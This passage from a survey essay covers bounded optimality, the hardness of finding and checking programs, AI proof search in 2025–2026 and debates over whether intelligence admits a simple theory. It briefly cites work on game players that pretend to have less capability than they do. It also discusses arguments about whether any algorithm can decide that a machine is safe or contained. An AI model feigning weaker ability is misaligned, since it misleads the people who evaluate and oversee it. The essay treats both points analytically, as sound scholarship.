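for every other program l′ and every n above some threshold. Here kM is the machine M made k times as fast, and V* is the program's lowest reward in any environment of complexity n. In other words, the program needs only a machine that is faster by a constant factor to do as well as any other program does on the original. Complexity theorists ignore constant factors in much the same way, and the algorithms they call optimal are a special case of this definition.

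A single program can have this property for all deadlines at once. It first runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. When the deadline arrives, the agent acts on the best answer so far.

To see how much faster the machine must be, suppose the deadline is t seconds, where t is at least 2^j but less than 2^(j+1). The program designed for 2^(j+1) seconds does at least as well as the best program for t, because it has more time. On the original machine, it finishes after at most

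1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(j+1) = 2^(j+2) − 1 seconds.

This is less than 4 · 2^j, and so less than 4t, so the program finishes before the deadline on a machine four times as fast. For example, if the deadline is 5 seconds, the agent needs the 8-second program, which finishes within 15 seconds on the original machine and 3.75 on the faster one. If each limit is b times the last, the speedup needed is b²/(b − 1). Doubling the limits minimizes this factor, which is 4 for b = 2 but 4.5 for b = 1.5 or b = 3.

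With the three rules, the schedule runs nothing in the 1-second slot, rule 1 in the next two slots and rule 3 in the 8-second slot. On the faster machine, it produces an answer worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. No program on the original machine can reach 0.7 before 7 seconds.

This guarantee limits how much extra speed the agent needs, whereas an approximation ratio limits how much reward it loses. An agent can therefore meet the guarantee and still lose much of the reward on the original machine. There, the schedule does not finish rule 3 until 11 seconds have passed. If the deadline is 10 seconds, the agent earns 0.2, while the best program for that deadline earns 0.7. An engineer may be able to avoid this loss by buying a computer four times as fast, but an animal has no way to get a faster brain. The schedule also requires someone to have already found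 the best program for each time limit.

### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have applied the same standard to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any observed behaviour, so researchers need a principle for choosing among them. Their principle is that the mind makes the best use of its limited time and computing power. They adopt bounded optimality partly because it is "attainable by its very definition". *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the approach as including the cost of thinking in the agent's utility function.

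Consider again someone who judges whether a tower of bricks will fall by imagining it a few times and choosing the more frequent outcome. Suppose they bet £1 at even odds, and the likelier outcome has probability 0.9. Their average profit is 64p with one simulation, about 76p with three and 79p with five. Exact calculation would earn 80p. If each simulation takes effort worth 2p, three are best, with a net profit of 69.5p, compared with 62p for one and 68.6p for five.

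The answer changes if bets follow one another without a break. If placing a bet takes a second and so does each simulation, the person earns 32p per second with one simulation and 19p with three. In 2014 Edward Vul and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about people who seem to decide from only a few samples. Under reasonable assumptions about the time each sample takes, many quick decisions can earn more than fewer careful ones. This explains why a well-designed agent might hold beliefs based on so few samples, though it does not answer Levy's complaint that such beliefs are far from Bayesian.

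The explanation depends heavily on the assumed cost. If simulations cost nothing, the person should run as many as possible, and if they cost 10p each, one is best. A psychologist who chose the cost to fit the behaviour could make almost any number of simulations look optimal, so the cost has to be estimated from separate evidence.

### Finding the program

The mail sorter's designer can work out the best sequence in advance, but people have to get their strategies some other way. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) reports that critics of resource-rationality object that accounting for the resources that thinking uses makes the optimisation problem harder. Its supporters reply that people use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to solve it approximately. But choosing the best heuristic for a situation is another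 hard problem, so people would need a heuristic for choosing heuristics, and then some way to find that one. Lieder and Griffiths end the regress by proposing that evolution has already found good mechanisms for most of our decisions.

The *adaptive toolbox* theory also relies on evolution or learning. Its supporters, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, think people use a collection of simple heuristics that suit their environment. Each heuristic is quick to apply, so the theory seemed to avoid intractability. In 2017, Maria Otworowska, Iris van Rooij and colleagues at Radboud University in Nijmegen proved that adapting the toolbox to an environment is NP-hard. In the university's announcement, *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017), van Rooij said that supporters of heuristics had been ahead of their rivals but had "now lost their lead".

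Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) restated and extended the proof in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*. They describe each situation by which events are present or absent. A heuristic is a list of instructions, such as "if the stranger smiles, trust them; otherwise, don't". A toolbox contains several heuristics and another list that selects which one to use. The toolbox's score is the fraction of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. The task is to find a toolbox that reaches a minimum score in a given environment without exceeding a size limit.

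The reduction starts from an NP-hard problem called Dominating Set. Suppose k fire stations must be placed so that every town either has one or borders a town that does. One way to translate this into a toolbox problem is to turn each town into both an event and a situation. In town A's situation, the events for A and its neighbours are present, and the satisfactory action is "yes". One extra situation has no events, and its satisfactory action is "no". The toolbox is allowed a single heuristic with k conditions. A heuristic that outputs "yes" if any of k chosen events is present, and "no" otherwise, is right in every situation exactly when stations in the corresponding k towns meet the requirement. Conditions that test for absent events don't help. A fast method for finding a perfect toolbox would therefore also be a fast method for finding the k towns.

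The problem remains NP-hard for any fixed minimum score above zero, because adding situations in which no action is satisfactory can lower the best possible score to that minimum. For example, if we add as many of these as there were situations originally, a toolbox that was perfect before now scores 50 per cent, and no toolbox can score higher. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a fast method could always get, say, 90 per cent of the best possible score for a given environment.

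Rich and colleagues also proved that finding a good toolbox remains hard even when one is guaranteed to exist. It remains hard, too, when the environment changes slowly, by one event, action or situation at a time. If a fast method could always update the toolbox after such a change, we could build up any environment piece by piece, updating the toolbox at each step, and so quickly adapt a toolbox to the whole environment.

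In a 2020 paper, Rich and colleagues extended the result to resource-rational minds and to minds made up entirely of specialised modules. They found the opposite for a classically rational mind, which always picks the action with the highest expected reward. A short program can do this by listing all the possibilities and comparing them, and evolution would only have to find that program. But the program would take an astronomical time to choose each action. In general, the hard computation has to happen either during evolution or when the agent chooses its actions.

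These results cover every possible environment, including ones that encode the fire-station problem. Evolution had to succeed in only one world, and Rich and colleagues suggest that this world must somehow be "friendly" to both cognition and evolution. They acknowledge that this is not yet an explanation. Sweers (2015), in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, had already begun to look for one by asking which restrictions make adaptation tractable, and found that only some do.

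A designer has more computing power than the agent and has to find the program only once. But if the only method is to search all programs, a designer with a billion times the agent's computing power can search programs only about 30 bits longer than the agent could.

### Comparing agents on different machines

Bounded optimality measures how well an agent uses its machine, so by itself it cannot rank agents by intelligence. A thermostat that runs the best possible program for its chip is bounded-optimal, while a chess program that wastes half of a supercomputer's computing time is not. Several recent theories describe limited agents without specifying a particular machine.

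Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines a system's *grasp* of a task as the performance it can reach with each amount of computation. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can reach every level of performance that the second can, with no more computation. Sunehag also fixes how much outside information each system may receive, because a hint can replace computation. In one example, a program searches for a secret n-bit string by trying every string that begins with a given hint. With a λ-bit hint, it may need 2^(n − λ) tries. For a 20-bit string, that is about a million tries without a hint and 1,024 with a 10-bit hint.

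This kind of comparison can cover both a thermostat and a supercomputer, but it does not always rank one system above another. One chess engine may play better with a second per move and another with an hour, so neither dominates. The comparison also depends on which operations count as work. Sunehag's theory limits the length of the input and the amount of work, much as AIXI*tl*, the computable substitute for AIXI, limits the length and running time of its candidate programs. Sunehag also gives a finite search for a routine that reduces the work needed on a set of training tasks.

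*General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a bounded agent by two numbers: the greatest depth of the goals it can pursue and how far its chance of achieving them may fall below an optimal agent's. This definition makes agents easier to compare, but because it leaves out the machine, it doesn't explain what any particular computer can achieve.

In games, limits on computing power can change which strategies are best. Suppose two players know they will play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. Betrayal is best in the last round, so it is also best in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that if each player is a machine with limited memory, with fewer states than an exponential function of the number of rounds, the players can reach an equilibrium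 in which they mostly cooperate. Russell and Subramanian describe this as essentially a bounded optimality result. In a related approach, *Will AI Trade?* (2025) defines a player's rationality as its capacity to carry out complex strategies, and considers players that pretend to have less of this capacity than they do.

### Checking what a program will do

A designer who has found a promising program still needs to know that it behaves as required. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can determine this for every program. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others don't.

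Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send a command to open a certain valve. For any program p and input x, we could write a new program that simulates p on x and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve if and only if p stops on x, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) stresses that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but that it is still possible to prove what a particular program does. A designer can choose a program that is easy to prove things about. For example, if a filter deletes every command to open the valve, the filtered program is safe whatever the rest of it does. That proof doesn't show that the program does anything useful, so a proof of bounded optimality requires more. Russell and Subramanian's approach is to specify the environment,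 the rewards and the machine, propose a method for constructing programs, and prove that the method always produces a bounded-optimal one, so that nobody has to check arbitrary programs.

Fox also disputes a 2021 argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, who used Rice's theorem to claim that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent or safely contained. Fox replies that these properties depend partly on how a program computes. People would hardly call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each question, even if it gave the same answers as a fast one. One can slow down any program without changing its outputs, so a property that includes a time limit does not depend on outputs alone, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it.

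This objection is correct, but it doesn't make such properties decidable, and Fox doesn't claim that it does. One can write a program that, on an input of n symbols, simulates p for n steps and opens the valve only if p has stopped by then. It always finishes quickly, and it keeps the valve closed on every input if and only if p runs for ever. An algorithm that recognised every program that is both fast and safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

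If a machine has a fixed memory and a fixed lifetime, an algorithm can check the machine's behaviour by trying every possible sequence of inputs. But an agent that receives one byte per second for an hour has about 10⁸⁶⁷⁰ possible input sequences, so the obstacle for real machines is usually intractability rather than non-computability.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests a more modest requirement for AI agents. An agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given the information, time and resources it had. To prove that an agent meets this requirement, someone would first have to define "reasonable". Bounded optimality is one precise, though very demanding, definition.

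Russell and Subramanian's proofs cover only very simple agents, and they expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when there are more programs to choose from. In their examples, the learning happens before the agent starts work. They noted that if an agent instead learns as it works and its program is too small, there may be no best configuration that stays largely stable, and the agent would have to keep rewriting itself as its current program became obsolete.

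## Finding mathematical proofs: success without a guarantee

A designer needs a proof to know that a program is bounded-optimal, and finding proofs is in general harder than any NP-hard puzzle. Yet machines became much better at finding them in 2025 and 2026. Mathematics is therefore a good place to test whether hardness results predict what an intelligent agent can do in practice.

### Why proof search is hard in general

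First-order logic is the standard formal language of mathematics. Its statements use words such as "and", "not", "for every" and "there exists". A proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check one easily. A computer can also search for a proof of a statement by checking all possible texts in order of length. This search eventually finds a proof if one exists, but otherwise runs forever.

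Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a first-order statement has a proof. For any program p, we can write a first-order statement that means "if a machine follows these rules, p eventually stops". If p stops, we can prove the statement by tracing p's steps. If p runs for ever, the statement is false and has no proof. An algorithm that could decide which statements have proofs would therefore solve the halting problem.

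Limiting the length of the proof makes the problem computable, but it is still NP-hard. Any list of 3-SAT conditions can be turned into the statement "some setting of these switches meets every condition". If such a setting exists, writing it down and checking each condition gives a short proof. Otherwise, the statement has no proof of any length. A fast method for deciding whether a short proof exists would therefore also solve 3-SAT, which is why Gödel's 1956 question to von Neumann about proofs of at most n symbols was so far-reaching.

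Even a simple part of mathematics can be intractable. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) discusses Presburger arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and addition but not multiplication. An algorithm can decide every statement in it. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that, for all large enough n, any such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of length n, where c is a positive constant. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸. The theorem doesn't assume that P differs from NP.

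### The argument from inherent difficulty

Rabin presented such results in 1974 as an obstacle to artificial intelligence. Dean and Naibo, who are philosophers of mathematics, brought the argument up to date. In outline, it runs:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding which statements have proofs accurately measures how difficult this is.
2. For the axioms and logics that mathematicians use, that decision problem has high complexity.
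3. If a problem has high complexity, deciding arbitrary instances of it is inherently difficult for any computer that people can build and use.
4. So AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

Premise 2 rests on theorems. Dean and Naibo defend premise 3 against the objection that it overlooks the parallel hardware that runs modern AI. They agree that a machine that could use unlimited processors would escape some of the limits, but argue that nobody could build one. Real chips multiply tables of numbers only up to a fixed size, so they can't change how computing time grows as problems get larger.

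Premise 1 needs more defence because mathematicians normally write informal proofs, which leave out many steps that a formal proof requires. Dean and Naibo grant that filling in these steps can be laborious, but argue that having the original idea is usually harder. They take more seriously the objection that the questions mathematicians choose to ask may be easier, or harder, than the general problem.

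They then examine three open questions that machines had helped to settle. In 1996 William McCune's program found a 13-line proof that answered a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra, after eight days and about 2.6 million attempts at rewriting formulas. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues studied ways of colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all share a colour. Their program found such a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists up to 7,825. The proof took up more than 200 terabytes. In the third case, a language model wrote programs that construct *cap sets*, collections of grid points with no three evenly spaced in a line. After about 2.5 million rounds of suggestions and tests, this method raised the record in eight dimensions from 496 points to 512.

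According to Dean and Naibo, all three successes were brute force, because the machines generated candidates and tested them. The questions also suited this method, since finding one suitable object was enough to settle each of them. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, has a different form. Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that it is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n,

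sum of the divisors of n ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln Hₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32. A single failure would refute the hypothesis, but checking individual cases could never prove it. Dean and Naibo acknowledged that one can still search for a proof, but they thought existing systems lacked the kind of reasoning needed to find one. They expected AI's influence on mathematics to be evolutionary, and suspected that it would be a long time before a machine solved a famous open problem.

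### AI's record in 2025 and 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a collection of research-level problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI models. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them when Epoch launched the collection in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. These problems already had known answers, so they are a weaker test than open questions.

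Early in 2026 OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of problems from mathematicians' research. The model solved two at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as its training continued. In May another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

In August OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. It said the computation that found all ten cost roughly $2,000. That figure excludes failed attempts, and the programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many there were. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but said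 it had not spent much on any of them.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. By then, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI was spending millions of dollars on computing for its attempt on the Millennium problems.

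The release of 6 October allows a better estimate of the success rate. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and used about three hours of computing per solution found. The resulting papers form 372 families. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of those it attempted.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge guided Claude towards the right approach but was surprised by what it did near the end. Within a day, the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library certified the proof.

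### Which premise the record strains

Premises 2 and 3 still hold because they are about arbitrary statements, and no machine can decide all of those. Premise 1 is weak where it uses the complexity of the general problem to measure the difficulty of the questions mathematicians ask.

Undecidability and NP-hardness arise only when one program has to handle infinitely many statements, so no hardness theorem of this kind can apply to a single statement. For example, a program that prints Alpöge's proof settles the Riemann hypothesis without any search, and a larger program could store the answers to all 4,000 problems that OpenAI tried. These programs are useless to anyone who doesn't already have the answers.

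Even an infinite collection of cases can be much easier than the general problem if it has enough structure. Dean and Naibo give the example of testing whether a number is prime. The number 2¹²⁷ − 1 has 39 digits, and trying every possible divisor up to its square root would take about 400 years at a billion per second. Numbers of the form 2^p − 1, where p is an odd prime, have a much faster test. It starts with 4, then repeatedly squares the result, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after division by 2^p − 1. The number is prime exactly when the remainder is 0 after p − 2 rounds. For 31, which is 2⁵ − 1, the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0, so 31 is prime. The 39-digit number needs only 125 rounds, few enough for Édouard Lucas to show by hand in 1876 that it is prime. Fast tests that work for all numbers were found only much later.

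Mathematicians' questions are also a small, structured set. People can state them briefly, they connect to existing theory, and someone usually has a reason to expect an answer. Nobody has shown that these features make proofs easier to find, but worst-case theorems are not evidence against it. Dean and Naibo conceded that they would have to question the relevance of their argument if the cases people care about turned out to be much easier than the worst case. They said that a machine solving a longstanding open question would be relevant evidence. By that test, the conclusion that AI would not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs now looks false.

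Blind search could not have found the Riemann proof, so it would be wrong to dismiss all the new proofs as more brute force. One team has compressed that proof to about 76,000 lines, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. At 40 characters a line, that is about 3 million characters. Even with only two choices for each character, there would be more than 10^900,000 texts of that length. A guided search may also generate and test candidates, but the amount of computation it needs depends almost entirely on the guidance, which the complexity of blind search doesn't measure.

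Some of the problems may have remained open mainly because too few people had tried the right combination of known methods. Mowshowitz reports that within a day of the August release, Alpöge had used Anthropic's Fable model to solve five of the ten problems again, without internet access. According to Scientific American, experts complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. In October, OpenAI's model proved the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), said the proof used many things people had "toyed with" but not put together.

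This explanation has limits. One of the August results was a lower bound on the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent. In the discussion of Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, two commenters said that the proof used techniques that had been standard for decades. Aaronson asked why, if so, such a famous problem had been stuck for so long. The same question applies even more strongly to the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had tried to prove.

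### Why a partial advantage can be enough

Hardness might instead limit how far the best agent can get ahead of its rivals. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern reconstructs an argument of this kind from the writer Ramez Naam. According to this argument, most of an agent's tasks are NP-hard or worse, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger instances than the next best. It therefore earns only slightly greater rewards, which have small long-term consequences.

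Naam applied the idea to the design of intelligent machines. If the effort required grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a machine only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. The new machine would have about 70 per cent of the first AI's intelligence.

Gwern rejects every step of the general argument. Agents rarely face worst cases, and near-optimal answers are often good enough. For example, researchers have found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest. An agent can also change the problem, as a warehouse robot that sees poorly can do by following lines painted on the floor. Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing, but a successful agent can acquire more. Because complexity classes ignore constant factors, two agents can be subject to the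 same theorem and still perform very differently.

Extra speed alone adds little if an agent has to search exhaustively, as with a designer who searches all programs for the best one. Better heuristics can help far more. Gwern quotes Aaronson's observation that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers. To outdo people, a machine would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than the ones people got from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

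A partial advantage can also decide who succeeds first. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Masullo had shared the draft with other mathematicians months earlier but had not finished it. Alpöge and Claude did not have to be good at proving arbitrary statements to complete a proof of the same hypothesis first.

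### What no theorem explains

Proof search has one very general guarantee. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that runs all programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the time, and checks whatever they print. If some program of ℓ bits finds a proof in t steps, Levin's method finds one in about 2^ℓ · t steps, plus the time for checking. For a program of 100 bits, 2^ℓ is already about 10³⁰, and a large language model takes up many billions of bits. The guarantee is therefore useless in practice, and it does not explain how a trained model can find a proof in three hours.

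No comparable theorem covers the methods that work. Dean and Naibo asked whether the earlier successes could be explained by formal properties of the methods or the problems, or were just luck. They suggested a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to the statements mathematicians are likely to pose, but knew of no general attempt to build one. An average-case theorem needs a stated distribution, and nobody has written down the distribution of mathematicians' questions. The trained models presumably have an inductive bias that suits these questions, but nobody can describe it precisely enough to prove what it can achieve. The successes of 2026 therefore show that machines can find such proofs without establishing that a mathematical theory of finding them exists.

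Without a theory, it is hard to tell what a failed attempt at a proof means. Anthropic reported that when Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026, it improved a known result but could not prove the hypothesis. A few months later, Claude helped find the proof. Henry Yuen had GPT-5.5 work on a favourite problem of his about quantum games, and the model made little progress. A month later, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved the problem. The roughly 3,600 problems still unsolved after OpenAI's October attempt may need a better model or only more computation, and some may have no proof from the standard axioms.

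Expert judgement has not made up for the lack of a guarantee. Understanding AI notes that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A group of expert forecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Specialists have also disagreed about how hard problems are to solve. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was surprised when AI refuted it, while Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it, felt vindicated.

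Mathematicians don't need a guarantee that their method will work, because they can check each result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how two groups checked Alpöge's proof. They ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. They also confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis.

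Such a check covers only the formal proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the paper published with it, although Hansen thinks the Lean proof solves the problem. For most of its choices, an agent has no checker like Lean. In Kosoy's two-button problem, the agent can check its answer only by pressing a button, which may put it in Hell.

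## Whether intelligence is simple enough for a useful theory

If intelligence is a jumble of abilities with little in common, there might be no useful theory of it, even if every problem in the previous sections had a fast algorithm with a good guarantee. People can study juggling, spelling and holding one's breath, but nobody expects one theory to cover all three.

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this doubt by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity. If a 2 kg cart moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1 kg cart and sticks to it, the pair moves off at 2 metres per second, whatever the carts are made of. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo argued that such an equation would have to describe practically the whole organism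 and its environment.

Ngo called the belief that intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality". People who hold it tend to expect a simple, powerful framework for intelligence in general, and to think that even an agent with limited computing power has a single correct degree of belief given its evidence. Ngo didn't claim that these ideas are all false, but thought intelligence was more like fitness, because human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy.

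AIXI can be defined in one line, but Ngo doesn't count it as a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, just as physics is not a simple and powerful description of biology. The laws of physics govern every molecule in a heart, but nobody would work out from them what the valves are for. Similarly, AIXI's definition doesn't include a way for an agent with limited time to tell which possible programs are worth considering.

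### What a theory of fitness can do

Kosoy replied that fitness has a good definition, the expected number of descendants. Ngo answered that one can define intelligence similarly, as expected performance on a broad range of tasks. But he said this definition only specifies how to measure intelligence, and a theory should include a model of how intelligence works.

Evolutionary theory shows how much one can do with a measure alone. If offspring resemble their parents, the Price equation gives the change in the average of a trait z over one generation:

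change in average z = Cov(w, z) / (average w),

where w is an individual's number of offspring and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. Suppose half the birds on an island have 10 mm beaks and raise one chick each, and the rest have 12 mm beaks and raise three. The covariance is 1 and the average number of chicks is 2, so the average beak grows by 0.5 mm. That is exact, but the equation doesn't explain why a longer beak leads to more chicks.

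Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that rationality is more like fitness than momentum, but still wanted a theory of it. Biologists had good reason to want the theory of evolution, and they have built other theories on the concept of fitness, such as kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could build much on such an imprecise concept. Programmers can write a search engine in a programming language without thinking about the underlying logic gates only because the gates almost never fail. If each of ten layers worked as expected 90 per cent of the time, all ten would do so only about 35 per cent of the time. Demski replied that confidence in a system can come from an argument with a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Computer security works this way, usually without an exact model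 of the attacker.

Ngo later narrowed the doubt to ideal cases. Fitness is a useful concept, but "perfect fitness" makes little sense, and the same may be true of perfect rationality. If so, it is a mistake to start with an ideal agent like AIXI and work down to real ones. Demski partly agreed, but pointed to *logical induction*, a computable method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It describes how beliefs should improve with more computation, though the method itself needs an enormous amount of it. Bounded optimality avoids Ngo's objection more completely, because the best program for a given machine exists whether or not perfect rationality makes sense.

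### Natural concepts and the floors of science

Kosoy expects intelligence to have a useful theory, based on the conjecture that natural concepts, such as intelligence, tend to have one. This conjecture needs a test of naturalness that doesn't depend on already having a theory of the concept. Otherwise one could call any concept natural once somebody had found a theory of it.

*The Plan* (2025) suggests that *natural latents* may be the only rigorous progress so far on the related problem of why different minds form the same abstractions. A natural latent is a quantity that accounts for everything the parts of a system have in common, and that can be estimated from only some of the parts. Suppose two people each watch 500 tosses of the same bent coin. Once they know how often the coin lands heads in the long run, one person's tosses don't help predict the other's. Each can also estimate that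 frequency separately, usually to within 4 or 5 percentage points. The coin's bias is therefore natural in the sense that different observers will arrive at it, but no comparable result shows that intelligence is natural in this sense.

Kosoy's other argument is that more general theories should be simpler, because describing a particular case takes extra information to specify which case is meant. A general theory of planets should be simpler than a full description of the Earth, and a general theory of atoms should be simpler still. Kosoy compares science to a tower with mathematics in use on every floor. The models on the higher floors are less accurate or have more parameters that must be measured.

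The Hodgkin–Huxley equations are a good example of a high-level theory. They describe how a nerve cell fires, but only after someone has measured several properties of its membrane. A white paper from IPAM, a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, cites them as a reason to think mathematics is the most promising language for any common framework for natural and artificial intelligence (IPAM, 2025).

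Kosoy pictures intelligence as having its own tower, whose lowest floor contains Solomonoff's theory, AIXI and limits on computation, such as "polynomial time", that do not depend on a particular machine. More exact limits belong higher up because they do depend on the machine. For example, a one-tape machine that checks whether a 1,000-letter text reads the same backwards has to move back and forth between the two ends, which takes about half a million steps. A two-tape machine can copy the text and compare the two in about 3,000 steps. For a text of n letters, the time grows like n² on the first machine and like n on the second, but it is polynomial on both.

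Kosoy considers the lowest level even more fundamental than physics, because it describes the principles by which agents learn physics. She concludes from Occam's razor that it must be simple. Ngo was not persuaded, and objected that people use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses even though mathematics is far more complex than the game. The example shows that a tool can be more complex than what it explains. Kosoy's argument from levels is better, since a theory of all minds need not include the details of any one mind. But a theory can be simple because it is fundamental or because it leaves out nearly everything of interest, and the argument doesn't show which would be true of a theory of intelligence.

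### Whether a true theory would help builders

Ngo argued that even a correct abstract theory might be of little use. A mathematical theory of evolution might predict that species adapt faster when there are predators, but it wouldn't help anyone build a better bird. An equally abstract theory of intelligence might predict only that agents with more computing power do better in new environments. Ngo also observed that computational learning theory, which includes PAC learning, had not been important to the success of deep learning.

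Kosoy replied that theory had played a minor role, because some deep learning algorithms are adaptations of algorithms with guarantees. One of these is *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the estimated long-term reward for every action in every state. After each step, it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If there are finitely many states, the table converges to the correct values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its corrections shrink at a suitable rate. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can handle far more states, but the guarantee no longer applies. So although the algorithm came from the theory, the theory doesn't explain why the deep version works.

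Kosoy thought cars were a better comparison than birds because engineers design cars from scratch, using mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics. Testing alone can miss rare disasters. If one car in 10,000 explodes, a test of 1,000 cars will probably not include an explosion.

Cryptography is Kosoy's most persuasive example. People used ciphers for thousands of years with almost no theory, and in the 1930s the subject might have looked too messy to have one. Cryptographers can now prove that many protocols are secure if a few conjectures about hard problems are true. The conjectures remain unproved, but experts have tested them far more thoroughly than anyone could test each protocol. This theory depends on some problems being intractable. But cryptographers can choose problems that suit their proofs, while an agent has to deal with whatever problems its environment contains.

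The dispute is partly about method. The commenter Villiam compared realists about rationality with early astronomers who insisted that planets move in circles. Those astronomers were wrong, but the people who found the true orbits were also looking for a simple rule. Ngo answered that planetary motion turned out to be easy to formalise, whereas people who study what makes start-ups succeed have learned more from experience than they could have from elegant equations with unjustified assumptions.

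In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) took nearly the opposite view of research on idealised agents. Altair found it hard to think of a relevant experiment, and argued that researchers need to understand the information they already have, not collect more. One critic replied that countless elegant theories describe nothing real, and that researchers can easily test their ideas on existing AI models. Both have a point, because the halting theorem needs no experiment to confirm it, but a proof can't establish that people's mental networks have small treewidth or that the world contains few traps.

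In a comment on Altair's essay, Ngo reported a dramatic change of mind and now endorses something very close to realism about rationality. But according to another researcher's account of a conference talk, Ngo now thinks of an agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents and considers AIXI irrelevant to understanding agency.

### One core or many tricks

Kosoy's 2018 essay on the learning-theoretic programme led to a more specific disagreement about what a theory would have to describe. Kosoy wrote that there might be one simple algorithm that can solve any problem in some very broad domain, or that intelligence might instead be a large collection of unrelated algorithms, each suited to its own problem and found by trial and error.

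Kosoy argued from human history that intelligence rests on a simple general algorithm. Evolution selected our ancestors for solving problems in a prehistoric environment, yet their descendants landed on the Moon. If evolution had produced only separate tricks for prehistoric problems, it would be an astonishing coincidence that they also worked for rocketry. If a simple general algorithm exists, trial and error has a reasonable chance of finding it, because simple programs are easier to find.

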